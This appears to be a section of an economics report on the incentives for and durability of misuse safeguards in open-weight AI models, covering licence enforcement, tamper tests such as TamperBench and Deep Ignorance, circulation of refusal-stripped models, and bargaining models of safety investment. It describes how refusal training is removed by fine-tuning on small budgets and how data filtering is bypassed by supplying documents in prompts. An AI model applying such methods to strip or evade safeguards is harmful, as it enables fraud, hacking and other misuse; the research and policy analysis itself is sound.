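### Enforcing a licence against hosts and against strangers

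An open-weight model runs "whether you complied or not" with its licence (tianpan.co, 2026), so the developer has to find any breach and then act on it.

Enforcing the licence against hosts looks feasible. They advertise the models they sell, they have revenue, and a developer can find many of them in a single marketplace. Suing a large host is more like suing a generic drug maker than suing patients. Hosts in countries whose courts would not uphold the licence are harder targets, as are companies that run the model privately for their own staff.

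People who remove safeguards are much harder to pursue. Heretic is a free program that strips the refusals from downloaded models. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times (in a report also carried by The Irish Times) that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. In 2026 a firm representing Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice about its altered Llama models, and the project removed them from every repository it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

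Heretic complied with Meta's notice, but then opened a mirror on a code-hosting site in Germany and began work on ways to keep its altered models available without relying on any one provider. The notice also could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the project's own statement, and Meta's exact legal claims are not public, so the case does not show whether a court would have upheld them.

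Heretic was also an unusually easy target because it has a public name and a known creator. Many other people can run the same program at home and publish nothing, so the developer never learns of the breach. Others upload altered models under pseudonyms, so the developer can see the model but doesn't know whom to sue. Enforcement fails in these two ways in Budish and colleagues' model, and both occur here.

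A developer might do better to pursue the sites that distribute the tools and altered models, much as an insurer is a better defendant than a patient. The sites do not always agree that anything should be removed. GitHub, which distributes Heretic, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code is educational and helps security researchers.

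Even a developer that could win may have little reason to sue. Amarin went to court because it could lose a sale each time a generic was prescribed for the heart use. When someone removes the safeguards from a model that Meta gives away, Meta loses no sale and would struggle to show lost income. It might sue to protect its reputation, but it would pay the legal fees while the main benefit of winning would go to potential victims of misuse.

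### Copying a safeguard and removing it

Suppose a new use for an old drug is worth $100 million a year to patients. Once generics arrive, the firm that discovered the use earns almost nothing from it, but patients still get the full $100 million, and possibly more because cheaper tablets reach more people. The harm is to future research, because firms foresee the loss and do not pay for the next trial.

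Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of harm a year if everybody left it in place, but so many would-be criminals remove it that it prevents only $25 million. The developer may be no worse off than the drug firm, since neither gets paid, but society loses $75 million a year of protection that somebody has already paid for. A prize equal to the full value of the discovery could correct the drug firm's incentives, but paying more than $25 million a year for the safeguard would make no sense, however the payer raised the money.

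A host that runs a model unaltered passes on its refusal training to every customer, whether or not the host pays the developer. The host would have to install the filters itself. In the drug case, copying causes the whole problem. Copying a model may also deprive its developer of income, but the refusal training that protects the public stays in place unless someone modifies the model.

Carpenter and Ezell note in a footnote on rejected products that a failed drug sitting on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, while somebody could steal and run an unreleased model. They add that intellectual property in most regulated markets addresses "illegal appropriation for profit, not for misuse". Stronger intellectual property rights over an open-weight model would likewise do more to protect the developer's income than to keep the safeguard in place.

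The users who remove a safeguard also tend to be the ones it was meant to stop. A fraudster has a much stronger reason to remove a model's refusal to help with fraud than a shop that wants a customer-service chatbot. Even if only 5% of users remove a safeguard, it loses most of its value if they include most of the people it was meant to stop.

Some people who remove safeguards mean no harm. The 13 million downloads of Heretic's altered models probably include many by people whose lawful requests the original models refused, such as security researchers who need working examples of malicious code. Their removals do the public little harm, but they make the problem harder to measure because download counts combine these users with the people the safeguards were meant to stop.

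### A benefit the user does not want

Generics reduce T*, the number of years a drug firm expects to be the only seller, to zero. They do not reduce π, the yearly profit an exclusive seller could earn, because patients still want the treatment, so restoring exclusivity would restore the investment. For a misuse safeguard, π is small because the users the safeguard stops do not want it and the people it protects are not the developer's customers.

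This makes misuse safeguards a worse case than new uses for old drugs. The developer is unlikely to be paid for safeguards even if nobody copies them, and removing them also destroys part of the benefit. A remedy that works for drugs, such as better information about what each patient is taking a tablet for, would solve neither problem.

Reliability work is a milder case. An insurer that uses a model to answer questions about claims wants correct answers and has no reason to undo the training that improves them. Its own fine-tuning may accidentally damage that training, but wrong answers hurt the insurer, so it has a reason to test for the damage and repair it. The improvement will therefore probably survive in the copies people use, just as generic tablets also work for a drug's new use. The developer's problem is the same as with drugs, because the insurer can download the improved model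 without paying for it.

The developer of an open-weight model may be better placed to recoup its spending than a drug firm whose patent has expired. It can sell access to the model, and it can require large hosts to reach an agreement with it, as Moonshot does. It can also keep its methods private and use them to make its next model more reliable. A particular piece of reliability work may still not pay for itself, but buyers want reliability and the developer has several ways to charge for it.

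## Measuring how much of a safeguard survives release

The earlier example, in which a safeguard prevents $25 million of harm a year instead of $100 million, assumed a durability of 25%. Nobody can observe the real figure, because people who remove safeguards rarely announce it and a crime that a safeguard prevents leaves no record. Researchers therefore try to remove a safeguard themselves on a fixed budget, then measure how harmful the model has become.

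### What a durability test measures

The budget may be set in money, hours of computing or training steps (small updates to the model's weights). Testers use it to try to undo the safeguard, then give the altered model harmful requests to see whether it complies and ordinary exam questions to see whether it can still reason. The exam questions are needed because careless tampering can damage a model so badly that it is of little use to a criminal, even if it complies with every request.

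*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models this way, using nine kinds of attack with 40 settings for each. It rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each attack, it kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam in general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the ratings can exaggerate the danger. On Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, an attack that maximised harmfulness alone cut the exam score from 59% to 18%.

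Such ratings can be converted into a share. If h is the harmfulness rating, then for a given attacker

durability = (h without the safeguard − h after the attack) ÷ (h without the safeguard − h before the attack)

Suppose a model scores 0.10 with its safeguard intact and 0.85 without it. If it scores 0.79 after the attack, 0.06 of the original 0.75 reduction remains, so the safeguard's durability is 8%. The starting score also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had little protection to lose.

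This measures a safeguard's durability against one attacker with one budget. The harm it still prevents across all users also depends on how many of the people it should stop have that budget or can get an altered copy of the model from someone who does.

### Filters and refusals in a downloaded copy

A filter around the model needs no such test, because its durability is zero against anyone who leaves it out. But a school that installs the filter still gets the full benefit, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* considers such tools well worth releasing alongside the weights.

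Refusal training has long been cheap to undo. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid it in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with under $200 of computing. Later models have been no more resistant. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models and found at least one attack on each that raised its harmfulness rating above 0.74 and left its general ability largely intact. Models of seven or eight billion parameters without special defences reached ratings between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller set of tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

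Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing safeguards used to require time and deep expertise but became far more accessible within a few months.

Some models have few refusals to remove. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined a task, but the testers easily got past those refusals.

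Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average rating of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless material and 0.85 after deliberate attacks.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to undo by simulating attacks during training, or by disrupting how the model processes harmful requests so that an attacker has more to rebuild. Papers that introduce these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. One step can cover many examples, so the difference in units may explain part of the gap.

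A comparison is fairer when every method faces the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested seven methods this way on three models of about eight billion parameters. In the two models that already had safety or chat training, four of the methods changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 compared with no defence. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, roughly what guessing would give, yet harmfulness after an attack still averaged 0.70 or more. The seventh method, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model but did not lower it on the other two.

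The researchers who invented TAR had also released their own protected model. It did somewhat better, with a worst-case rating 0.12 lower than that of the undefended model. But it scored only 18% on the exam, against about 45% for the undefended model, and less than a third of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Releasing such a model would deter ordinary customers as well as attackers.

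The original reports were not necessarily wrong, because several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried an attack of at most 64 steps with very little harmful material. A method called Booster, which they tuned for this weaker attack, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, neither Booster nor TAR kept any of the three models below 0.82, and someone who has the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps. Inventors also have to choose their test attacks before publishing, while an outsider can study the finished defence and look for the attack it handles worst.

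### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

The effect of filtering the training data lasts longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strict filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version, used only in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

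To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also prepared a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

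The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

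Running 10,000 steps costs an attacker little. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which comes to about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each processor. An attacker who can afford that can probably afford 20,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text would be the greater obstacle. Their benchmark and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on expert material, though they did not test this. Once someone had assembled and shared such a collection, the next attacker would pay only for the computing.

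One of several ways around filtering is to give the model a document containing the facts it never learned. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help to read it. The model could still help, though, if it understands the document better than that person does.

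Filtering training data appears to keep knowledge out of a model but not to prevent harmful behaviour. Other teams found that their models were sometimes easier to trick after they filtered out toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can become willing to be abusive or comply with a harmful request without seeing any particular document. If so, filtering would do little to prevent fraud, because writing a convincing fraudulent email requires no rare knowledge. Its effect on hacking is harder to predict, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

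The 10,000-step result comes from the team that built the filter, so it deserves the same caution as the early reports on tamper-resistant training. *TamperBench* focuses on refusals and does not settle whether the filtering result holds up. Other evidence is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, cites other work in which filtering reduced knowledge of biological risks. It also cites one test in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and another in which it failed for narrower scientific topics.

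### Common errors in reading the tests

Most of these results come from small models, and the few direct comparisons don't suggest that larger ones resist better. Under the same kind of attack, Hossain and colleagues got a rating of 0.93 from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.83 from the 8-billion-parameter version. The effect of model size on data filtering is unknown. Larger models learn more from each document, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses might matter more. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weaker than other models of their size and had no chat training, so they are an uncertain guide to commercial products.

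Another error is to treat a failed attack as proof of safety, because a better attack may exist. If testers undo a safeguard for $200, anyone with $200 and the same skill can do it, so a test can put an upper limit on durability. It can't establish a lower limit, which would matter to anyone who made payment conditional on passing such a test.

Testing one kind of attack is not enough either. The most effective attack in *TamperBench* caused the most harm in 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used only that attack would have underestimated the danger in the other seven. A tester who only fine-tuned the *Deep Ignorance* models would have missed what they could do when given a document in the prompt.

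### Altered models in circulation

Even an accurate estimate of what it costs to remove a safeguard can mislead, because only one person has to remove it. That person can publish the altered model for everyone else to download for free. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, not the typical user.

Sharing models with their safeguards removed is common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories, or project pages, on Hugging Face connected with safeguard removal. Only 3,471 held original altered models. Another 8,164 held compressed versions, which need less powerful hardware, 547 held blends of several models, and 178 held datasets. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that included or recommended an altered model, so people who install one may never have to look for an altered model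 themselves. An AI model did the sorting, so the counts probably include some mistakes.

Counts based on uploaders' labels are lower but show rapid growth. Michigan Public found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 under "abliterated", a common label for models with their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 in July under that label and two similar ones. Hugging Face has since removed one model that its maker marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain.

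These figures don't show how many people use the models, or for what. Download counts can understate use as well as overstate it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, notes that if a company downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of staff, that counts as one download. It still finds that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use, so they are better for comparing models than for counting users.

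The evidence of harm is firmer for images than for text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For cyberattacks, government testers have mainly measured what open models could do. AISI warns that publishing the weights of a highly capable hacking model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It had models attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. Neither open model got as far as the best closed ones.

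AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

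### When another model will do

An attacker who cannot remove a model's safeguards can switch to a model without them, provided it is good enough for the job. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with possible military uses, that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

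This is displacement, and it reduces the value of a safeguard even if the safeguard itself remains intact:

harm prevented = H × d × (1 − s)

Here H is the harm the safeguard would prevent if everyone left it in place and had no alternative, d is its durability, and s is the share of the people it still stops who switch to an equally capable model without it. In the earlier example, H was $100 million a year and d was 25%. If s is 80%, the harm prevented falls from $25 million to $5 million a year, and so does the most anyone should pay the developer for the safeguard. A more durable safeguard gives more people a reason to switch, so s may rise with d.

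How soon an alternative arrives depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

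For misuse, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. The tests differ, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July. Public tests may also understate the gap. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions had stayed private.

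These estimates concern the protection that closed developers provide. If a hosted model refuses to help with an attack, an open model with the same ability may be available roughly half a year later, and AISI treats that interval as time for defenders to prepare. A safeguard on an open-weight model may give defenders no extra time, because an equally capable open model may already be available. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, had been available to download for almost four weeks. Even a perfect misuse safeguard on Ergo would do little to stop someone able to run Kimi, unless Kimi's safeguards were equally hard to remove.

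A durable safeguard on Kimi K3.1 Pro could have prevented more harm, since no other open model matched it. But that advantage lasts only until a rival catches up. If that took three months and everyone blocked by the safeguard then switched to the rival, a safeguard preventing $25 million of harm a year would prevent about $6 million in total. A better product can also make an investment in a drug obsolete, but patients benefit from the better product.

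Displacement is rarely complete, because two models with the same overall score may differ in a particular dangerous skill, and some people will not bother to look for an alternative. Hardware also limits the choice. The original Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so someone with a single gaming processor has to choose among much smaller models. A safeguard on the best of those could still make a difference, though probably not for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models of any size within a year.

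## Estimating the developer's return on safety work

A developer can gain from safety work in two ways. Buyers may pay more for a safer model, and the developer may pay less for the harm its model does. Over the time a model is in use,

Return = s·V·T + L·d·H·T − c

V is the yearly value of the work to buyers, s is the share of that value the developer captures as income, and T is the number of years of use. As before, H is the yearly harm the safeguard would prevent if nobody removed it, and d is the safeguard's durability. L is the share of the harm that the developer pays for in damages, fines or settlements. The work costs c. In the earlier formula for displacement, s was instead the share of people who switch to another model.

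Without its middle term, this condition is nearly the same as the one for drug research, with s·V as the yearly profit. But copying reduces T* to zero for a drug, whereas it lowers s for an open-weight model. The model stays in use after other companies start hosting it, but much of the income goes to them.

### A stylised example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a piece of safety work costs $5 million and stays in use for two years. It is worth $10 million a year to buyers and would prevent $30 million of harm a year if nobody removed it. The table shows the developer's return in millions of dollars.

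| Share captured (s) | Share of harm paid for (L) | Durability (d) | Income from buyers | Payments avoided | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | any | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.2 | +4.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | any | 12 | 0 | +7 |

A developer that pays for none of the harm loses $3 million however long the safeguard lasts, so it has no financial reason to make the safeguard durable. If it pays for 20% of the harm, it breaks even at a durability of 25%. Liability is a much weaker incentive when the safeguard is easy to remove. At a durability of 10%, the developer would have to pay for half of the harm to break even. With no liability, it needs to capture 25% of the value to buyers to break even.

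The safety work is worth doing in every row of the table. Even at a durability of 10%, buyers and potential victims together gain $26 million from the $5 million spent, if the people the work stops don't switch to another model.

Two years may be too long a value for T, since Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro little more than three months after those of Kimi K3. If T is six months, the result in the third row changes from a gain of $4.2 million to a loss of $2.7 million. Reusing the same methods in the next model would lengthen T again.

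### Income from hosted access

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, earns most of its income from hosted access. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan ($142 million), nearly five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) reports that the hosted platform brought in 86.5% of that revenue. Z.ai still made an adjusted loss of about 1.96 billion yuan, twice its revenue.

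Publishing the weights quickly exposes this income to competition. Epoch AI tracked GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai put on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August 2026 while releasing the weights. 张 summarises the results in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Twelve rivals were selling the model a day after the release. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model grew by 17% over that time, but Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70%.

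Epoch AI also estimated that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of s. The true share is probably lower, because buyers value a model at more than they pay for it and DeepSeek has to cover its computing costs out of the 8%. But the figure is an average over everything the models do, and the share could be higher for a safety improvement that draws customers to DeepSeek's own service.

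Licence fees could raise the developer's share of spending. The American research firm Rhodium Group found that cloud platforms usually pay nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they host, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). 张 cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from services based on Kimi K3. A developer that received 8% of spending directly and 30% of the other 92% would receive about 36% in total. Setting s to 36% changes the result in the first row of the example to a gain of about $2 million. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, are also looking for ways to charge abroad, and 钛媒体's *免费的代价* describes open-source licences as becoming a tool for this.

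A developer can keep filters on its own servers, so it might, for example, capture 60% of the value of a filter but 10% of the value of better refusal training, though nobody has published a measurement of either. If the formula is right, open-weight developers should be most willing to spend on the safeguards they do not release.

### What business customers pay for

Zhang Wenhao, whose company builds AI agents on other firms' models, told 北京商报 that corporate customers now ask whether a model can complete a task accurately, keep costs under control and protect their data. V is therefore clearly above zero for work on accuracy or data security.

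In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on the servers of government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. These installations had a gross margin of 48.8%, compared with 18.9% for hosted access. A bank that already pays for installation and upkeep may well pay for reliability too, even if it could download the weights for free. But the cost of delivering and maintaining each installation does not fall much as the business grows, and Z.ai has cut back on them. In the first half of 2026, they made up 13.5% of revenue.

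Other companies collect much of what customers pay for trust. Airbnb told CNBC that it uses Chinese open-weight models only to a limited extent and "exclusively through U.S.-based, certified providers", according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Whatever Airbnb pays for that reassurance goes to those providers. Specialist firms also sell safety tools for open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues cite Protect AI's Guardian platform as an example. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) describes a survey of 400 American business decision-makers that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned in September 2026. In that survey, only 10% of AI developers did further training on a model, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner.

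The sums are also small. In the Menlo survey, open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.70 for closed ones. Open models account for only 4% of what American companies spend on models, and 89% of that spending goes to Chinese models, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). But the market is growing. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of businesses that spend money on AI were paying a platform that serves open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

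### Reputation and sales of other products

There is little evidence that misuse safeguards earn a developer a better reputation with customers. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half, 凤凰网科技 reports. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. Coinbase uses the models for routine jobs such as reviewing code and summarising documents, so it loses nothing if they fail to refuse harmful requests. One customer is weak evidence, but Coinbase's choice is what we would expect if buyers care about price and performance and mostly ignore misuse safeguards.

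Investors may matter more than customers. Rhodium estimated that DeepSeek was valued at about 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at about 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). A company whose value depends so much on future income could lose far more from a scandal that frightens investors than from lost sales. This is a plausible reason to spend something on safety, but the valuations, which both companies reached while giving their models away, are not evidence that investors reward such spending.

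Large companies can also earn from products they sell alongside a free model. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, is working with Tongji Hospital on models for medical imaging. If the hospital trusts the model, it may rent more computing from Alibaba, which would then earn money from the model's reliability without charging for the weights. Start-ups have fewer such products. MiniMax earned 20.9% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from advertising in Talkie, its companion app. But only about 6% of the people using its apps paid for them, and the apps had a gross margin of 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for its services for developers and companies. 钛媒体's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026) puts MiniMax's net loss for the first half of 2026 at $358 million, on revenue of $117 million. A safety failure in Talkie would damage MiniMax's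 reputation, so the company has a reason to prevent one. But it can do so with filters inside the app, which don't protect people who download a MiniMax model.

### Avoided payments for harm

Whatever the law says about developers' liability, L is probably small in practice when a model is misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. The harm from fraud committed with a downloaded model can be all three. A victim who wanted compensation from the developer would first have to find out which model the fraudster had used, and the only record of that may be on the fraudster's computer.

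Even where liability makes a developer pay for harm, its savings from a safeguard are a poor measure of the public benefit. Suppose a safeguard drives every fraudster from one developer's model to a rival's. The first developer no longer pays for the frauds, so its return goes up, but the victims lose as much as before.

### When buyers put no value on a safeguard

For a misuse safeguard, V is often zero because the people it protects are not the model's buyers. The return then depends entirely on liability, regardless of the share captured. In the stylised example with L at 0.2, the safeguard would need a durability of about 42% to break even, far more than refusal training has achieved against a determined attacker.

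V can also be negative. Refusal training blocks some lawful requests, and the customers who make them would pay to remove it. If a safeguard costs buyers $2 million a year in blocked work, a developer that captures 10% of buyers' value loses $0.4 million over two years, and one that captures 60% loses $2.4 million. So stronger exclusivity would encourage research on old drugs but could make a developer less willing to add an unpopular safeguard.

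Companies that put their own name on a public chatbot are an exception because they value refusals. But they can get much of the same protection by buying a filter from any vendor.

### A model of bargaining over safety

The formula takes the share captured as given. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how that share is determined by bargaining between one provider that hosts a model and several competing firms that use it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

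The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates an access fee with the provider. The agencies then decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally how much to sell. Everyone can foresee the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one.

An agency's cost per sale, leaving aside the fee, is a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β. Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, counted so that n = 1 means no work beyond the baseline, and k is the amount the agency adds. General data helps less with a particular agency's task, so the exponent ρ is between 0 and 1. The cost of errors that more data could remove is b, and β measures how quickly more data removes them. Each agency adds

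k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

A measures how much an agency's profit falls when its cost per sale rises, and λ is the agency's price for a unit of data. Each agency has a target level of safety, k_m, and makes up any shortfall left by the provider.

The provider chooses n = max(1, min(n_s, n_b)). If it charges a flat subscription,

n_s = (mφρλ ÷ λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA ÷ λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

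where m is the number of agencies, λ_p is the provider's price for a unit of data, and φ is its bargaining power, the share of each agency's gain that it obtains as a fee. The first quantity applies while the agencies still do some of the work, so that the provider is saving them money. The second applies once the provider does so much that they stop. If the provider charges by the token instead, it invests less.

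### Why the provider is underpaid and its customers still invest

The provider has already paid for the safety training when it negotiates its fees, and turning down a deal would not recover that money, so it receives only the fraction φ of what each agency gains. The agencies would be better off as a group if they paid the provider to do more safety training, but each negotiates its own fee, and no single deal covers the benefit to all of them.

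As an invented example, suppose there are ten agencies, each with a safety target of 8, everyone pays 1 for a unit of data, and ρ and φ are both 0.5. The provider then chooses n = 6.25, a quarter of the n = 25 that would maximise the industry's total profit.

Each agency reaches its target of 8 in both cases. The provider's 6.25 units count for 2.5 towards the target, and each agency adds 5.5. If the provider used 25 units, they would count for 5 and each agency would add only 3. The industry would then spend 54 on extra safety data instead of 60.25, because the provider would do work once that ten agencies would otherwise each do themselves. As long as the agencies are still adding their own safety training, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe. It makes them less safe only where the provider should have gone beyond the agencies' own target.

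The agencies invest so much because an agency with fewer costly mistakes can take sales from its rivals. If the ten agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given cut in one agency's costs raises its own profit by four times as much as it raises the industry's, because three-quarters of its gain comes out of its rivals' profits. Tsoy concludes that downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. However, adding competitors can lower the safety target, because each agency then sells less and has less to gain from reducing its errors.

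### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator in Tsoy's model could set a minimum level of safety for the finished product. This has an effect only if the minimum is above the agencies' own target. The agencies then have to do more, and the provider does at least as much as before because it can charge for saving them the extra work. If the minimum is too strict, the agencies may stop using AI.

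The regulator could instead audit the provider and require a minimum n. The agencies would respond by doing less, though total safety would not fall. A moderate requirement can raise the industry's profit while the agencies still do some of the work. In the invented example, requiring n = 25 would save the industry 6.25 in data costs. Too strict a requirement could drive the provider out of the market.

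Fines for accidents raise b, which raises the agencies' target. But b does not appear in n_s, so while the agencies are still adding to the provider's work, higher fines make them do more and leave the provider's effort unchanged. The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. Paying part of the agencies' data costs raises their target and makes the products safer. Paying part of the provider's costs at first only leads the provider to do work the agencies would have done, and it raises overall safety only once the agencies have stopped adding their own. It still saves the industry money, and Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover some of the subsidy by taxing the participants.

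Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety investment stays the same because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability encourages safety work by making errors more expensive, but it also discourages it by reducing everyone's profits and so the amount of business that safety work protects.

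The result for shifted liability holds only if the provider can raise its fees. A developer that gives its model away can't pass the cost on, so it would bear the full liability, which would change its incentives. All of Tsoy's results on regulation also assume perfect enforcement.

### A provider with no bargaining power

In an appendix, Tsoy extends the model to several providers and to open weights. A rival provider gives the agencies a better alternative if negotiations fail, so they pay lower fees. Safety investment does not change, because the alternative lowers the provider's total earnings but not what it gains from one more unit of safety data. This result requires an obstacle to switching, such as the cost of rebuilding software around another model. Otherwise, providers would undercut one another until none earned anything.

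Tsoy treats an open-weight model in much the same way, as another alternative that lowers a hosted provider's fees without changing how much it invests. Lower fees could still matter if they left the provider unable to cover its costs. Agencies that use the open-weight model start from the n = 1 baseline and do the rest themselves, so their products are generally less safe than those of agencies using a provider that invests on everyone's behalf.

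The appendix does not cover the incentives of the developer that publishes the weights, but the formulas imply that this developer does no safety work beyond the baseline if customers can download the model and pay nothing. In that case φ is zero. Both n_s and n_b contain φ as a factor, so they are zero too, and n = max(1, 0) = 1. In the invented example, each of the ten agencies would then have to add 7 units itself, and the industry would spend 70.

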